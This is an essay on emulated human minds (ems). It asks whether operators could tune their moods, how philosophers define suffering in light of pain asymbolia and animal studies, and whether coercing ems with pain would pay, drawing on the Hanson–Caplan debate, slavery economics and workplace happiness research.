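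Deep brain stimulation has had fairly encouraging results. Mayberg's group followed 28 patients for up to eight years and found that at least half were still responding to treatment in each year from the second onwards. In an earlier study, her colleagues switched off the stimulation in the first three patients, who relapsed, and did not repeat this with the others. The current seems to keep mood up without permanently resetting the brain. That would matter less in an em than in a patient, because a software setting needs no battery and can stay in place for as long as the em runs.

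For short-lived copies, the operator could improve an em's mood, save her before the effect faded, and start every day's copies from that state. The improvement wouldn't fade because no copy would live long enough to adapt. A long-lived em who had to remember yesterday's work would need a lasting change, and only a long test could show whether it lasted.

### What a calmer mind might lose

The clearest harm shown so far from lacking pain is that people who cannot feel it injure themselves. This matters less for an em whose virtual body cannot be injured. Fatigue and worry would be riskier to remove, because they can also warn of dangers outside the body. If a lawyer stopped feeling tired at six in the evening, her concentration might still be failing, and she would have lost her main reason to stop before she missed a clause in a contract.

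Alexander expects employers to want something like this. On Slate Star Codex, he describes workers on a permanent simulated version of the stimulant Adderall, whose minds can no longer wander from the job. Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that breaks make people more productive for reasons that have little to do with motivation, so a worker who never wants a break could still need one. He adds that a wandering mind can find problems and opportunities that a focused one would miss. Researchers have measured the benefit of breaks in human workers, but it is conjecture that a tuned em would need them as much, or that suppressing its stray thoughts would make it less productive.

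Reducing suffering might also impair learning. Cameron has long had memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence, and mice with raised anandamide have trouble with short-term memory. Christelle Langley and colleagues (2023) gave 66 healthy volunteers either the antidepressant escitalopram or a placebo for at least three weeks. On two reward-learning tasks, those who took the drug became less sensitive to feedback. That is a real drawback in people, although the tasks were artificial and the volunteers were not depressed. We can only guess whether an em who didn't much mind her manager's criticism would also learn less from it.

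Removing fear can make people reckless. A woman whom researchers call S.M. has a rare disease that destroyed both her amygdalae, small brain structures involved in fear. When Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to an exotic pet shop, she repeatedly asked to touch the dangerous snakes. A man had once held a knife to her throat in a park, and she walked through the same park the next day. Her brain damage was far more drastic than a careful operator's adjustment would be, and Cameron's calm does not seem to have made her seek out danger. S.M. could also still feel some kinds of fear, and she panicked when researchers gave her air high in carbon dioxide. An em with no fear of consequences might sign bad contracts, but nobody has tested how much fear people need for good judgement.

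Flattened motivation is a familiar side effect of treating distress. Guy Goodwin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 669 people taking antidepressants for depression, and 46% reported some emotional blunting. Depression itself can blunt emotions, so the drugs may not have caused all of it. An operator could try to compensate by stimulating an em's reward system, but this might only make the em want to work without enjoying it. Employers might accept some flatness if the work got done.

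More selective changes might avoid some of these drawbacks. Hanson suggests that ems could suppress sexual desire with a switch they consciously control, and an operator might give the lawyer a similar switch for worry. She could leave her worry on while she checked a contract and turn it off at eight in the evening. Living patients cannot control their moods this precisely, and nobody knows whether an em that could turn off worry at will would reliably turn it back on for work the next morning.

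## Can a mind suffer without caring that it suffers?

An operator who adjusts an em's brain might leave a bad feeling in place and change only how the em responds to it. Suppose the emulated lawyer has a headache while working on a lease. Her operator changes one setting, and she goes back to work, reporting that her head still hurts but the pain no longer bothers her. Patients on morphine often describe their pain similarly. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in this state is suffering, because they disagree about whether minding a feeling is part of what makes it bad.

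### Five definitions of suffering

In his book *Suffering and Virtue* (2018), the philosopher Michael Brady defines suffering as an unpleasant experience that the person having it wants to stop. A climber who doesn't mind that their legs ache is having an unpleasant experience but isn't suffering. By this definition, the lawyer stopped suffering when she stopped minding her headache, even if it was still unpleasant.

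On Chris Heathwood's theory, the headache would no longer be unpleasant either. In *The Reduction of Sensory Pleasure to Desire* (2007), he argues that a sensation is unpleasant because the person having it wants, for its own sake, not to be having it. Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, describes an older version of this idea, which George Pitcher proposed in 1970. For Pitcher, being in unpleasant pain means feeling that part of one's body is damaged or under threat, and wanting that feeling to stop at once. One reason to accept such theories is that a headache, an itch and the taste of sour milk don't seem to have any one feeling in common, but people want to be rid of all three.

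Other philosophers hold instead that unpleasantness is a quality we feel, and that we want unpleasant sensations to stop because they have it. (Aaron Smuts has defended the matching view of pleasure, that enjoyable experiences are enjoyable because they feel good.) If suffering is just having a feeling that is bad enough, an operator could stop the lawyer from minding her headache, and she would suffer as much as before but no longer ask for help.

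This view fits how people talk, though that doesn't settle the matter. If someone asked the lawyer why she wanted a headache to stop, she would probably answer that it felt horrible. If feeling horrible were just her wanting it to stop, her answer would explain nothing. Heathwood could reply that the lawyer wants to be rid of the throbbing and pressure she feels, which aren't bad in themselves, and that evolution could explain why nearly everyone dislikes them.

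A fourth definition treats suffering as distress at a threat to something one cares about, where distress means unpleasant emotions such as fear, grief or shame. Kious (2025) develops this definition in *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, building on an idea from the physician Eric Cassell. In this sense, an em could suffer badly from losing its family even if it never felt pain, and an em that cared about nothing could not suffer however much its head hurt.

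Kious, a psychiatrist, also thinks that distress matters less morally than most people assume, because it mainly serves to alert us to other things that matter. He imagines two men who arrive at a hospital with equally serious heart attacks, one terrified and the other calm after years of meditation. He argues that the terrified man has no stronger claim to be treated first. By the same reasoning, an operator who stopped the lawyer from minding that she had lost touch with her brother would remove her distress but leave the loss it alerted her to.

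Metzinger (2015), in *What If They Need To Suffer?*, adds a condition about ownership. He argues that to suffer, a system must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states that feel bad, and experience those states as undeniably real and as its own. An operator could therefore end the lawyer's suffering by making her headache seem like a reading on a dial, or like somebody else's headache. Metzinger also describes a suffering system as one that wants its experience to end, so an em that had completely stopped minding would probably not meet his conditions.

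This method carries some risk. People with depersonalisation disorder feel detached from their bodies and emotions, and many find the detachment itself very distressing. An em whose headache no longer felt like hers might find the change frightening.

### Patients who say it hurts but don't mind

The best-known examples of people who feel pain without caring about it are those with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. They say they feel pain, but they don't wince, pull away or complain. They differ from the people with SCN9A mutations, who feel no pain at all.

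In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients whom they had pinched, pricked, squeezed and touched with painfully hot and cold objects. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reports that some laughed and none got angry with the people doing it. Three of the patients also took a test with an electric current. On average, they first called it painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. But their endurance, which depends on the gap between the current a person calls painful and the one they call intolerable, was more than 600% greater. A patient in a 1937 study said of a painful stimulus that "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

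Bain gives several reasons for believing that these patients do feel pain. They felt it normally for years before their strokes or tumours, so they presumably know what "pain" means. When someone hurts them, they sweat and their hearts speed up, as happens in other people.

People with pain asymbolia also ignore dangers that have nothing to do with present pain. Most did not react when investigators came at them with hammers or needles, or warned them that something was about to hurt. One man recognised the sound of a lorry's horn but did not get out of the way, and the lorry nearly ran him over. Some patients put their fingers into flames. If asymbolia only made pain less unpleasant, it would be hard to explain why the man ignored the lorry, since people who can't feel pain still try to avoid injury.

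In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, the philosopher Colin Klein tries to explain all of this by arguing that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about the integrity of their bodies. On this account, their pain is normal, and they are indifferent to it for the same reason they are indifferent to the lorry. As Bain interprets the theory, their pain is as unpleasant as anyone else's but does not motivate them.

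Bain agrees that asymbolics have stopped caring about their bodies, but he thinks this changes the pain itself. In his view, a person in unpleasant pain experiences part of her body as damaged and the damage as bad. Someone who no longer cares about her body can still feel the damage, but it no longer seems bad to her, so the pain isn't unpleasant. His main evidence is that Berthier's patients reported no unpleasantness at all, which would be strange if they were in agony and merely unmoved by it.

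The difference matters a great deal for ems. Suppose an operator made the same change to the lawyer's brain and then burned her virtual hand. She would sit there smiling whether Bain or Klein is right. If Bain is right, she would feel a neutral burning sensation, but if Klein is right, at least as Bain interprets him, the burn might feel as awful as ever.

The patients' testimony is weaker evidence than it first seems. Griffith and Kind point out that many of them had also lost some ability to understand or produce speech. One woman said that a pinprick to her hand hurt, but only after the examiner asked whether it did. She then touched her chest and wondered whether her heart was hurting. Two patients in a 1948 study repeatedly denied that a needle hurt, even when it drew blood. Griffith and Kind conclude that philosophers should stop using asymbolia as an example of pain without unpleasantness.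 Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that these reasons for rejecting the usual interpretation are fairly weak. Bain calls his own conclusions tentative because detailed case studies are few and old. Berthier's current test depends less on fluent speech, but only three patients took it.

### Surgery and morphine

Doctors have produced a milder kind of indifference in many more people. In a cingulotomy, surgeons destroy a small part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each half of the brain, towards the front. In 2016, Justin Sharim and Nader Pouratian reviewed 11 studies of the operation, covering 224 patients with severe long-term pain, and found that more than 60% had significant relief. *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (Oswell, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) says that destroying this region relieves patients'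 emotional suffering but leaves them able to judge how intense their pain is.

Lobotomy, a cruder operation that cuts connections in the frontal lobes, had a similar effect. Bain notes that patients who had lobotomies for chronic pain said they still felt the pain but no longer minded it. Unlike asymbolics, however, they still winced at new pains. He suggests that the operation made them less anxious about their chronic pain and its cause, without making the pain less unpleasant.

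So "it doesn't bother me" can mean at least two things. The lawyer might mean that she has stopped worrying about her headache ruining the evening's work, or that the headache itself has stopped being unpleasant. An operator who heard her say it would not know which had happened.

Morphine is harder to interpret because it has more than one effect. Patients often say that it makes pain less bothersome without taking it away. But in 1979 Richard Gracely and colleagues gave volunteers fentanyl, another opioid, and then stimulated the nerves in their teeth. The drug lowered their ratings of the pain's intensity but not of its unpleasantness, the opposite of what the patients' remarks would suggest. An opioid's measured effect probably depends on the dose, the kind of pain and how researchers word their questions.

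### Switching off the unpleasantness in mice

Neuroscientists can silence chosen groups of cells in mice much more precisely than surgeons can in patients. Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, first looked for cells in the basolateral amygdala that respond to pain. They fitted nine mice with miniature microscopes and recorded 3,397 neurons while touching the animals' paws with a pin, water at 55°C or something very cold. About 24% of the active neurons responded to at least one of these. Around 6% responded only to painful things, and not to other unpleasant ones such as bitter tastes and loud noises.

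Corder and colleagues then turned the cells off in other mice. They pricked the mice's paws and used a genetic technique to make the amygdala cells that became active produce a receptor. They then silenced those cells with a drug that acts on the receptor. The mice still noticed pins and heat and jerked their paws away, but they spent much less effort tending the paw or trying to escape. On a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other, they entered both ends more often than untreated mice and stayed longer. They were as anxious as before in a standard maze test and still liked sugar water.

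Mice with an injured nerve normally find even mild cold unpleasant and avoid it. When Corder and colleagues silenced the corresponding cells in injured mice, the mice showed almost no preference for a comfortable chamber over a cold one.

Oswell and colleagues studied morphine's effect in the cingulate cortex of mice. Healthy mice on a hotplate usually lick a paw about a second after pulling it back. A low dose of morphine lengthened this delay to about 7.2 seconds without slowing the initial reflex. Morphine did not lengthen the delay in mice that lacked opioid receptors only in the cingulate cortex. It did in mice that had no opioid receptors except those the researchers had restored there. The researchers then used a gene therapy to silence cingulate cells that carry these receptors on command. Injured mice licked their wounds less and spent less time showing typical pain behaviour, and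 the effect was as strong after a week of daily doses as on the first day. Their sensitivity to a light touch did not change.

These results show that a brain can still detect injury and respond to it by reflex after losing much of its motivation to do anything more. They don't directly show that the pain felt less bad. Licking and fleeing are signs of caring, so a mouse in agony that had lost the drive to act might behave the same way.

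One test by Oswell and colleagues helps with this problem. They let mice move between two chambers, and whenever a mouse entered one of them, a light silenced its pain-responsive cingulate cells. Mice with nerve injuries came to prefer that chamber, and they still preferred it on a later day when the light was off. Uninjured mice had no preference. If the light had only made the mice less inclined to respond to pain, they would have had little reason to seek it out, so it more likely relieved something they disliked. The review *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* describes a rat experiment that fits this explanation. Blocking opioid signals in the cingulate cortex stopped rats from preferring a place where they had had pain relief, even though their paws were still less sensitive.

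The chamber test is evidence against the idea that the treatment only makes mice passive while leaving them in agony. It can't settle the argument between Heathwood and his opponents, since Heathwood would say that removing the wish for pain to stop is the same as removing its unpleasantness.

### Wanting something without liking it

Motivation can also continue, or even grow, without the feeling that usually goes with it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting" from "liking" in rats. He measures liking by their reactions to taste. Rats lick their lips at something sweet, and gape and shake their heads at something bitter.

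In 1989, Berridge and colleagues destroyed almost all the cells that supply dopamine to the front of some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips as much as ever when researchers put sugar on their tongues. In a 2003 study by Susana Peciña and colleagues, mice with a mutation that gave them about 70% more dopamine than normal ran harder for a sweet reward but didn't seem to enjoy its taste any more than other mice did.

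In a 2020 study, Shelley Warlow, Berridge and a colleague stimulated part of the amygdala in rats whenever the animals touched a rod that gave them an electric shock. The rats kept going back to the rod, although there is no sign that the shocks had become pleasant.

Human examples are more ambiguous. In 1972, Robert Heath reported on an experiment that aimed to change the sexual orientation of a 24-year-old man known as B-19. The man could stimulate his own brain by pressing a button, which he did up to 1,500 times in three hours, and he protested when staff disconnected him. Heath wrote that the man felt pleasure, alertness and warmth. Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have since argued that little in the record points to intense pleasure, and that the electrode may mostly have made him want to press the button again. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode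 for chronic pain who stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. The stimulation gave her erotic feelings but also anxiety. She asked her relatives to keep the device from her and then demanded it back.

If a brain can want sugar without liking it, a brain might also try hard to end a state that doesn't feel bad, or dislike a state without trying to end it, though pain may not work like reward in reverse. Berridge's results do not refute Heathwood, because the urge that drew rats to the rod may be quite different from a wish about one's own experience. A rat could be drawn to the rod and still want each shock to stop. For the same reason, an operator who saw an em stop avoiding something could not conclude that the em had stopped disliking it.

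### Why pain is hard to ignore

So far, caring has meant little more than wanting a feeling to stop. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky tried to explain what happens in the rest of the mind when the feeling continues. His *From Pain to Suffering* (2005) uses "pain" for the first sensations after an injury, "hurting" for their early effects, and "suffering" for a state in which those effects have spread enough to disrupt the person's other plans and goals. In his example, a woman named Joan hurts her knee while she has an important report to finish. She tries to keep working, then drops her pen to look for a pill, and before long can think only about the knee. Minsky suggests that asymbolics may have lost some of the brain processes that start this cascade.

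Minsky considers the objection that the machinery could do its job without making anyone feel uncomfortable. He answers that feeling uncomfortable largely consists of having one's other thoughts disrupted. If he is right, the lawyer who went back to her lease and concentrated on it wasn't suffering.

This account explains well why severe pain is so destructive, but it doesn't work as a definition of suffering. Minsky observes that pleasure also makes it hard to think about anything else, so disruption can't be what makes pain bad. And someone with a dull toothache can work all day and still be miserable.

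In *The Agony of Reason*, the philosophers Matthew Fulkerson and Jonathan Cohen ask why people can't reason themselves out of pain. They compare two decisions. Someone who chooses the beach over an afternoon's work may feel little further desire to work. But someone who decides to stay still for a painful two-minute injection has to keep fighting the urge to move, even though she has no doubt that the injection is worth it.

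Fulkerson and Cohen explain the difference by distinguishing two ways suffering motivates people. A pain in the leg gives someone a reason to find out what is wrong with the leg, and that reason disappears if a doctor she trusts tells her nothing is wrong. It also makes her want the pain itself to stop, and the doctor's news does little to change that. People with nerve damage can know that their pain is a false alarm and still organise their whole day around it. Fulkerson and Cohen think this conflict causes further suffering, such as helplessness and depression. So the lawyer would get little comfort from knowing that her virtual hand could not really burn.

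In humans, at least, it seems hard to get the protection that pain provides without the unpleasantness. Fulkerson and Cohen cite attempts to give people who can't feel pain an artificial warning, such as a bell or a flashing light. Users tended to ignore the warning unless the designers made it so intense that it was itself a kind of suffering, and even then they mostly tried to switch it off.

### Four lawyers with a burned hand

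Applying the definitions to one case makes them easier to compare. Four copies of the lawyer each spill scalding virtual coffee on their left hands, and the operator carelessly lets the same damage signal reach all four brains for a minute. "Feeling" here means the painful experience itself, and "caring" means wanting it to stop or being moved by it.

The first copy has an unaltered brain. She yelps, shakes her hand and can think only about the pain. The second feels no pain, but the signal still gives her an urge to pull her hand away and check it. The third feels the burn in full detail and could rate its intensity for a doctor, but she has no wish for it to end and keeps typing. The signal has no effect on what the fourth copy feels or wants, and she learns about the spill when she sees the stain.

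| Definition of suffering | Feels and cares | Cares but feels no pain | Feels pain but doesn't care | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unpleasant experience one wants to stop (Brady) | Suffers | No | No | No |
| A sensation that is unpleasant because one wants it to stop (Heathwood) | Suffers | No | No | No |
| An experience with a bad felt quality | Suffers | No | Suffers, if the quality is still there | No |
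| Distress at a threat to what one values (Kious) | Suffers | Yes, if she is frightened for her hand | No | No |
| A bad state that one experiences as one's own (Metzinger) | Suffers | No | Probably not | No |
| A cascade that disrupts other goals (Minsky) | Suffers | Only if the urge takes over her mind | No | No |

The copy who cares but feels no pain might still suffer, because an urge she couldn't satisfy could itself become unpleasant. All the definitions could then count that as suffering. Otherwise, the serious disagreement is about the copy who feels the burn and doesn't care.

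Whether she is suffering depends partly on what the operator did to her. If the change worked as Bain thinks asymbolia does, the burn stopped being unpleasant when she stopped caring about her hand, and even someone who believes in a bad felt quality could agree that she is fine. If the change left that quality alone and only cut its connection to her wishes, someone who believes in it would say she is in terrible pain. Mice chose the chamber with the light, and asymbolics reported no unpleasantness, which suggests that in real brains the bad quality and the wish for it to stop usually go together. It is also hard to imagine someone in agony not objecting to it at all. These are reasons to think she is probably all right, but the operator would still be taking a risk with her.

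A worse mistake would be to block her actions while she still cared about the pain. Some patients wake during surgery in agony but can't move or cry out because drugs have paralysed their muscles. An em in that condition would desperately want the pain to stop, so it would be suffering by every definition in the table.

The safest course is to remove both the feeling and the caring, since the copy with neither isn't suffering on any of these views. The operator can easily do this for a burn by stopping the signal, but the lawyer's boredom and worry have no such signal to stop.

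### Could an em that didn't care still do its job?

An em that didn't care about its body could probably do office work, because a virtual office has no real flames or lorries to injure it. But the change would do little to reduce suffering, since the operator can already leave out bodily pain. To stop the lawyer minding boredom, criticism and insecurity, the operator might have to make her care less about her work and her future.

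A general loss of caring would be much more damaging. Berridge's rats without dopamine would have starved next to their food. In 1999, the neuropsychologist Ronald Cohen and colleagues found that even a cingulotomy for pain left patients doing less on their own initiative a year later, for example when a task required them to come up with their own responses. A lawyer with the same problem might answer every question she was given but never think to question her client.

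She might still be able to work if someone kept telling her what to do. In the 1980s, the neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, who could spend hours doing nothing without feeling bored. Some of them could still do demanding mental tasks when someone prompted them. An em in this state might check one lease after another as long as her manager handed them to her. She would be a poor choice for any job that involved noticing problems nobody had mentioned.

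It would be better for the lawyer to care about the lease and not about her own discomfort. Fulkerson and Cohen imagine "hyper-rational" creatures that work this way. When something goes wrong, they treat it as information, act on it if they have good reason to, and feel no further pull once they have decided. Such a lawyer would add the missing clause after her manager pointed it out and would not spend the evening smarting from his remarks.

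Nobody has shown that a human brain could be changed so neatly. People ignored the painless alarms, which suggests that, at least for bodily injury, wanting to escape an unpleasant feeling is much of the reason people deal with its cause. That may be less true of mistakes in contracts. Lawyers often correct clauses without being upset, so the emulated lawyer might not need to feel bad to fix her mistake.

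## Would contented or distressed workers be more profitable?

The emulated lawyer may not need to feel bad about a missing clause to add it. But if feeling bad made her even slightly better at finding missing clauses, her employer would have a reason to leave the feeling in. At subsistence wages, a firm could go out of business if its comfortable workers were a few per cent slower than its rivals' workers.

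### Hunger and pain as gauges

Hanson once expected ems to suffer because suffering is useful. In *True Em Grit*, a post on Overcoming Bias from around the start of 2011, he answered readers who thought ems would feel no hunger or pain because they would not eat, fall ill or have biological bodies. He replied that ems would still need resources and their minds would still collect errors, so it would be useful to redirect their hunger to track the resources they lacked and their pain to track their defects. He concluded that ems should feel "hunger, pain, desire, and deep frustration", though he thought they might still be happy on average, in a gritty, self-denying way that he associates with farmers. Four years later, he told the *Superintelligence* reading group that ems would have no hunger or pain unless they wanted them.

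An operator could do part of this without altering the brain, by sending the lawyer the bodily signals of hunger whenever her bank balance ran low. Since she can already read her balance, adding hunger would be worthwhile only if it made her act on the figure sooner, and it might also distract her from her legal work by making her think about food.

The philosopher David Pearce had already proposed an alternative in BLTC's *The Reproductive Revolution* (2008), the text of a talk about redesigning human biology to abolish suffering. He argues that an organism can behave sensibly as long as it notices whether things are getting better or worse for it. Its experiences could all range from "wonderful" to "not-quite-as-wonderful". Some people with chronic pain live within a similarly narrow range at the other end, where every choice is between bad and slightly less bad.

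Suppose the lawyer would feel −2 if she checked a lease again and −6 if she sent it off with a mistake, so she checks it. If her operator added 10 to everything she felt, checking would feel like 8 and the mistake like 4. The gap would still be four points, so she would have the same reason to check, but neither would feel bad.

However, adding the same amount to everything would change her choices about how long to continue. If every hour at work feels like −2 and being switched off counts as zero, she would rather be switched off. If every hour feels like 8, she would rather continue. An employer who wanted workers to stay would have a reason to make everything feel better, but one who wanted short-lived copies to end on schedule might prefer that they not enjoy their lives too much.

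Workers might ignore a small dip in bliss, just as people who could not feel pain ignored the painless alarms that engineers gave them. Pearce argues that happiness need not reduce motivation, since the happiest people tend to be the most motivated and depressed people struggle to do anything. He contrasts the idle contentment that opiates produce with energetic, high-dopamine states. The causation could partly run the other way, since getting things done cheers people up. Still, Jo Cameron, who feels very little pain or anxiety, had a career as a teacher.

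Pearce was writing about living brains. In a September 2025 interview with Ludwig Raal, he said he believes no classical digital computer can be a unified mind, so he would presumably say that ems feel neither bliss nor pain. His idea about gradients doesn't depend on that belief, so we can apply it to ems if we assume he is wrong about computers.

### Caplan's case for threats

In a July 2016 reply to Hanson, Caplan explains why he expects something much worse than farmer-style grit.

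1. Most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them.
2. People would at first decide which brains to copy and what situation the copies woke up in, and self-interest would guide them.
3. They would choose docile people to copy.
4. They would find out what each person could do at full stretch, by testing a few dozen copies whose lives depended on the result.
5. They would threaten all the other copies with horrible pain if they did any worse.

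Caplan adds that treating ems nicely would cost more and more as their economy grew, so he sees little reason for owners to become kinder later.

No slave owner in history could have tested copies of a worker. Owners of human slaves had to guess how much each one could do. If they set the quota too high, they punished people for failing at the impossible, and if they set it too low, the slaves could take it easy. On Econlib (2016), Caplan gives the extreme case of an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output and then has to kill nine-tenths of the workforce. An owner of a thousand copies of one lawyer could use tests on copies to set a quota just within the lawyer's reach. Nearly all of the copies would meet it, so the owner would rarely have to carry out the threat.

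Copying would also let an operator terrorize many workers by punishing only one. The operator could punish an em for a week, save it, and start 10,000 workers from the saved state. Every worker would remember the week, though the punishment would have used about one minute of running time per worker.

Peter McCluskey, in a comment under Caplan's post, doubts that owners would know this much. A test shows how a worker will do on the next job only if that job resembles the last one. An owner who knows how fast the lawyer checks a standard lease still doesn't know how long an unusual dispute should take her. Ems' speed would also make them hard for humans to supervise. If a human owner inspected a team of kilo-ems once a day, nearly three years would pass for them between inspections. Fast ems could do the supervising, but McCluskey expects em managers to feel for em workers much as human managers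 feel for human ones. That is only mildly reassuring, because prisoners put in charge of other prisoners have often been brutal.

### Hanson's answers

Hanson argues in *The Age of Em*, in a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, that because pain is extremely rare as a punishment at work today, it probably does little to motivate people in advanced jobs. Caplan reasonably replies that employers who hurt free workers would lose them, so the rarity of such punishment doesn't show how well it would work on people who cannot leave.

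Hanson therefore looks at slavery, where workers could not leave. *The Future of Slavery*, another of his posts on Overcoming Bias, describes several ways owners have controlled slaves. Under what he calls full control, the slave decides almost nothing and the owner uses pain freely, as with galley rowers, silver miners and cotton pickers. Domestic slaves and slaves in complex jobs more often had some discretion and could keep part of what they earned, and their owners seldom hurt them. Other owners let slaves live almost as free people while paying off a debt, or sold them their freedom outright. Hanson accepts that American plantation slaves probably produced more under threat of pain. He expects the same of a few em jobs, but he expects most to be complex work, where motivation matters a lot and a resentful worker can do a lot of damage.

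Hanson also argues that slavery has been uncommon, even in societies that allowed it. *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, by the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), corrects several details. Hanson put slaves at about 10% of the population of the American South, which is roughly right for the United States as a whole, but they made up at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. He suggested that failures in credit markets might explain why slaves did not buy their freedom on credit, but historians have found well-developed credit markets that helped people buy slaves. He also counted indentured servants, who sold their labour for a fixed term, as temporary slaves, which Bradley Hansen says no historian he knows of would do.

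Slavery was a normal and profitable way to organise work in a large, modern, exporting economy. Econlib's *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought* puts the average return on a slave in the South at 8 to 10% a year, and it took a war to end slavery there. Hanson could fairly reply that most of these people were growing cotton and that few ems would do anything similar, but that argument depends on the kind of work, and the rarity of slavery adds little to it.

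Hanson also says in *Caplan Debate Status* that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment for their ems or die against their will. He imagines highly paid people at the peak of their careers, who could insist on good terms. Those terms would protect ems only while somebody enforced them, and one careless volunteer would be enough to get around them. A participant in *Superintelligence 18* observed that some egoists do not identify with their copies and might agree to copying with practically no assurances. Hanson concedes that if owners could legally enslave even one productive em, its copies could fill every slave's job.

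He has a better answer on docility. He found no evidence that buyers in the American South paid more for docile slaves, although they did pay more for artisans. Psychologists group docility with passivity, which tends to go with neuroticism, and neurotic people are on average less productive. An owner who selected for docility might therefore get obedient but less productive workers.

Hanson offered on Econlib (2017) to bet $10,000 at even odds that people would say in a survey that we should avoid hurting ems. He points out that viewers already feel this way about the robots in *Westworld*. He might well win the bet, but viewers don't have to give up anything to sympathize with the robots, and many people who say they hate cruelty to animals buy the cheapest chicken.

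Caplan's main example of terror working on clever people is the Soviet nuclear programme, where Stalin's physicists could not flee, feared execution if they failed, and produced a bomb quickly. The case shows that frightened people can do excellent science, and so that terror can work on complex tasks, but it shows less than Caplan thinks. The Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in 1949, four years after Stalin ordered a crash programme, and they had stolen American plans to work from. The Americans had needed about three years, without plans to copy or threats of execution. Stalin also gave the successful physicists money, cars and country houses, so we cannot tell how much of their effort came from fear.

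### Effort and care

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economist Stefano Fenoaltea proposed a theory of when slave owners use pain and when they use rewards. He distinguishes work that mostly takes effort from work that mostly takes care. Under close supervision, the threat of pain gets a lot of effort out of people, but it is much worse at making them careful, because anxiety interferes with thinking and resentful workers may damage things on purpose.

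This explains why forced labourers in the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, carried and ground the ore while skilled free men cut it from the rock. It explains, too, why a high proportion of the slaves who mined gold in the Chocó region of Colombia gained their freedom, since extracting gold from loose deposits took care. Fenoaltea also compares the value of the property a careless worker could ruin. In the American South, this was about $200 of buildings, animals, tools and land improvements per slave, roughly a quarter of an average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, the land improvements alone were worth about five times the price of the slave who tended them. He thinks this is why slave gangs were less efficient on Roman estates than on American plantations.

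Experiments on fear and pressure fit the theory fairly well. In 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson taught mice to choose the brighter of two boxes by giving them electric shocks for mistakes. The mice learned faster with stronger shocks when the difference in brightness was obvious, but learned fastest with moderate shocks when it was subtle. In a 2009 study, Dan Ariely and colleagues offered villagers in India small, medium or very large payments for doing well at games of memory, skill and creativity. Those offered the largest payments, which could total about half a year's ordinary spending, did worst. If the prospect of losing a large prize makes people perform worse, the prospect of torture probably does too, though nobody has tested this.

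An emulated lawyer's work depends almost entirely on care. She has to notice missing clauses, and an owner can't tell by watching her whether she is trying to. Restoring her from a backup each morning would remove her resentment, but it would not calm her while the threat lasted or undo a bad lease that a client had already signed. Caplan's methods might be better suited to sorting thousands of similar items under time pressure, but Hanson expects automation to have taken most of those jobs.

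Fenoaltea adds in a note that if labour is so plentiful that a worker produces no more than it costs to keep her, nobody gains by owning her. This applies to ems more than to anyone he was writing about, because Hanson's em economy comes close to that condition. An owner could rent the same computer to a free em and collect almost everything she earned as rent, without paying for guards. So enslaving her is profitable only if threats raise her output above what she would produce freely, by enough to cover the cost of watching her.

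Freedom wouldn't protect her from pain that really did raise output. Free ems who arranged to have themselves hurt whenever they slacked would then earn more than those who did not, and could afford to make more copies. We can therefore mostly ignore who owns the em and ask which moods go with good work. (Some owners might hurt ems for reasons that have nothing to do with profit, and output figures would not stop them.)

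### Bostrom on whether efficient work would be fun

*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), makes this the central question. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to ask how we would feel if we had to work all day and never saw our families. Owners could adjust an em's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and in a competitive market they would choose whichever mood was most profitable.

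Bostrom considers the happiness of most people today only weak evidence that emulated workers would be happy. He cites worldwide surveys in which people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4. If natural selection has left humans moderately cheerful, perhaps moderate cheerfulness helps them get things done. But what helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help modified minds in a virtual office.

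He also suggests that people might be more cheerful than their work requires because a cheerful person looks healthy, popular and confident of the future, which makes others want her as a friend or ally. If cheerfulness evolved as this kind of advertisement, it could waste energy in a worker whose employer already knows everything about her. An employer who has tested 500 copies of the lawyer does not need to see her smile, but her clients and colleagues might.

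Bostrom then imagines that joyful workers are too fond of creative leaps, and that the best attitude for most jobs is "a sullen or anxious fixation" on avoiding mistakes. He compares full effort to running on a steep treadmill, gasping, with no break until death in 49 years. He also allows that joyful eagerness might be best for most jobs, in which case an em's life could be close to paradise. He doesn't say which is more likely, and claims that nobody knows. There was less evidence when he wrote than there is now.

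### Mood and output in human workers

*Happiness and Productivity* (Oswald, Proto and Sgroi, 2015) tested whether happiness makes people more productive, using several hundred British students. The students added columns of two-digit numbers for ten minutes and earned money for each correct answer. Some first watched a comedy clip or received free chocolate, fruit and drinks. Across three kinds of experiment, the students cheered up in this way were about 12% more productive. They completed more sums but were no more accurate. In a fourth study, students who had suffered a bereavement or serious illness in the family tended to be both less happy and less productive.

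Clément Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward studied about 1,800 people who sold phone and internet contracts at 11 British Telecom call centres. Each week for six months, the workers reported how happy they were by choosing from a row of faces. The researchers matched the answers to company records and found that people were about 13% more productive when happy.

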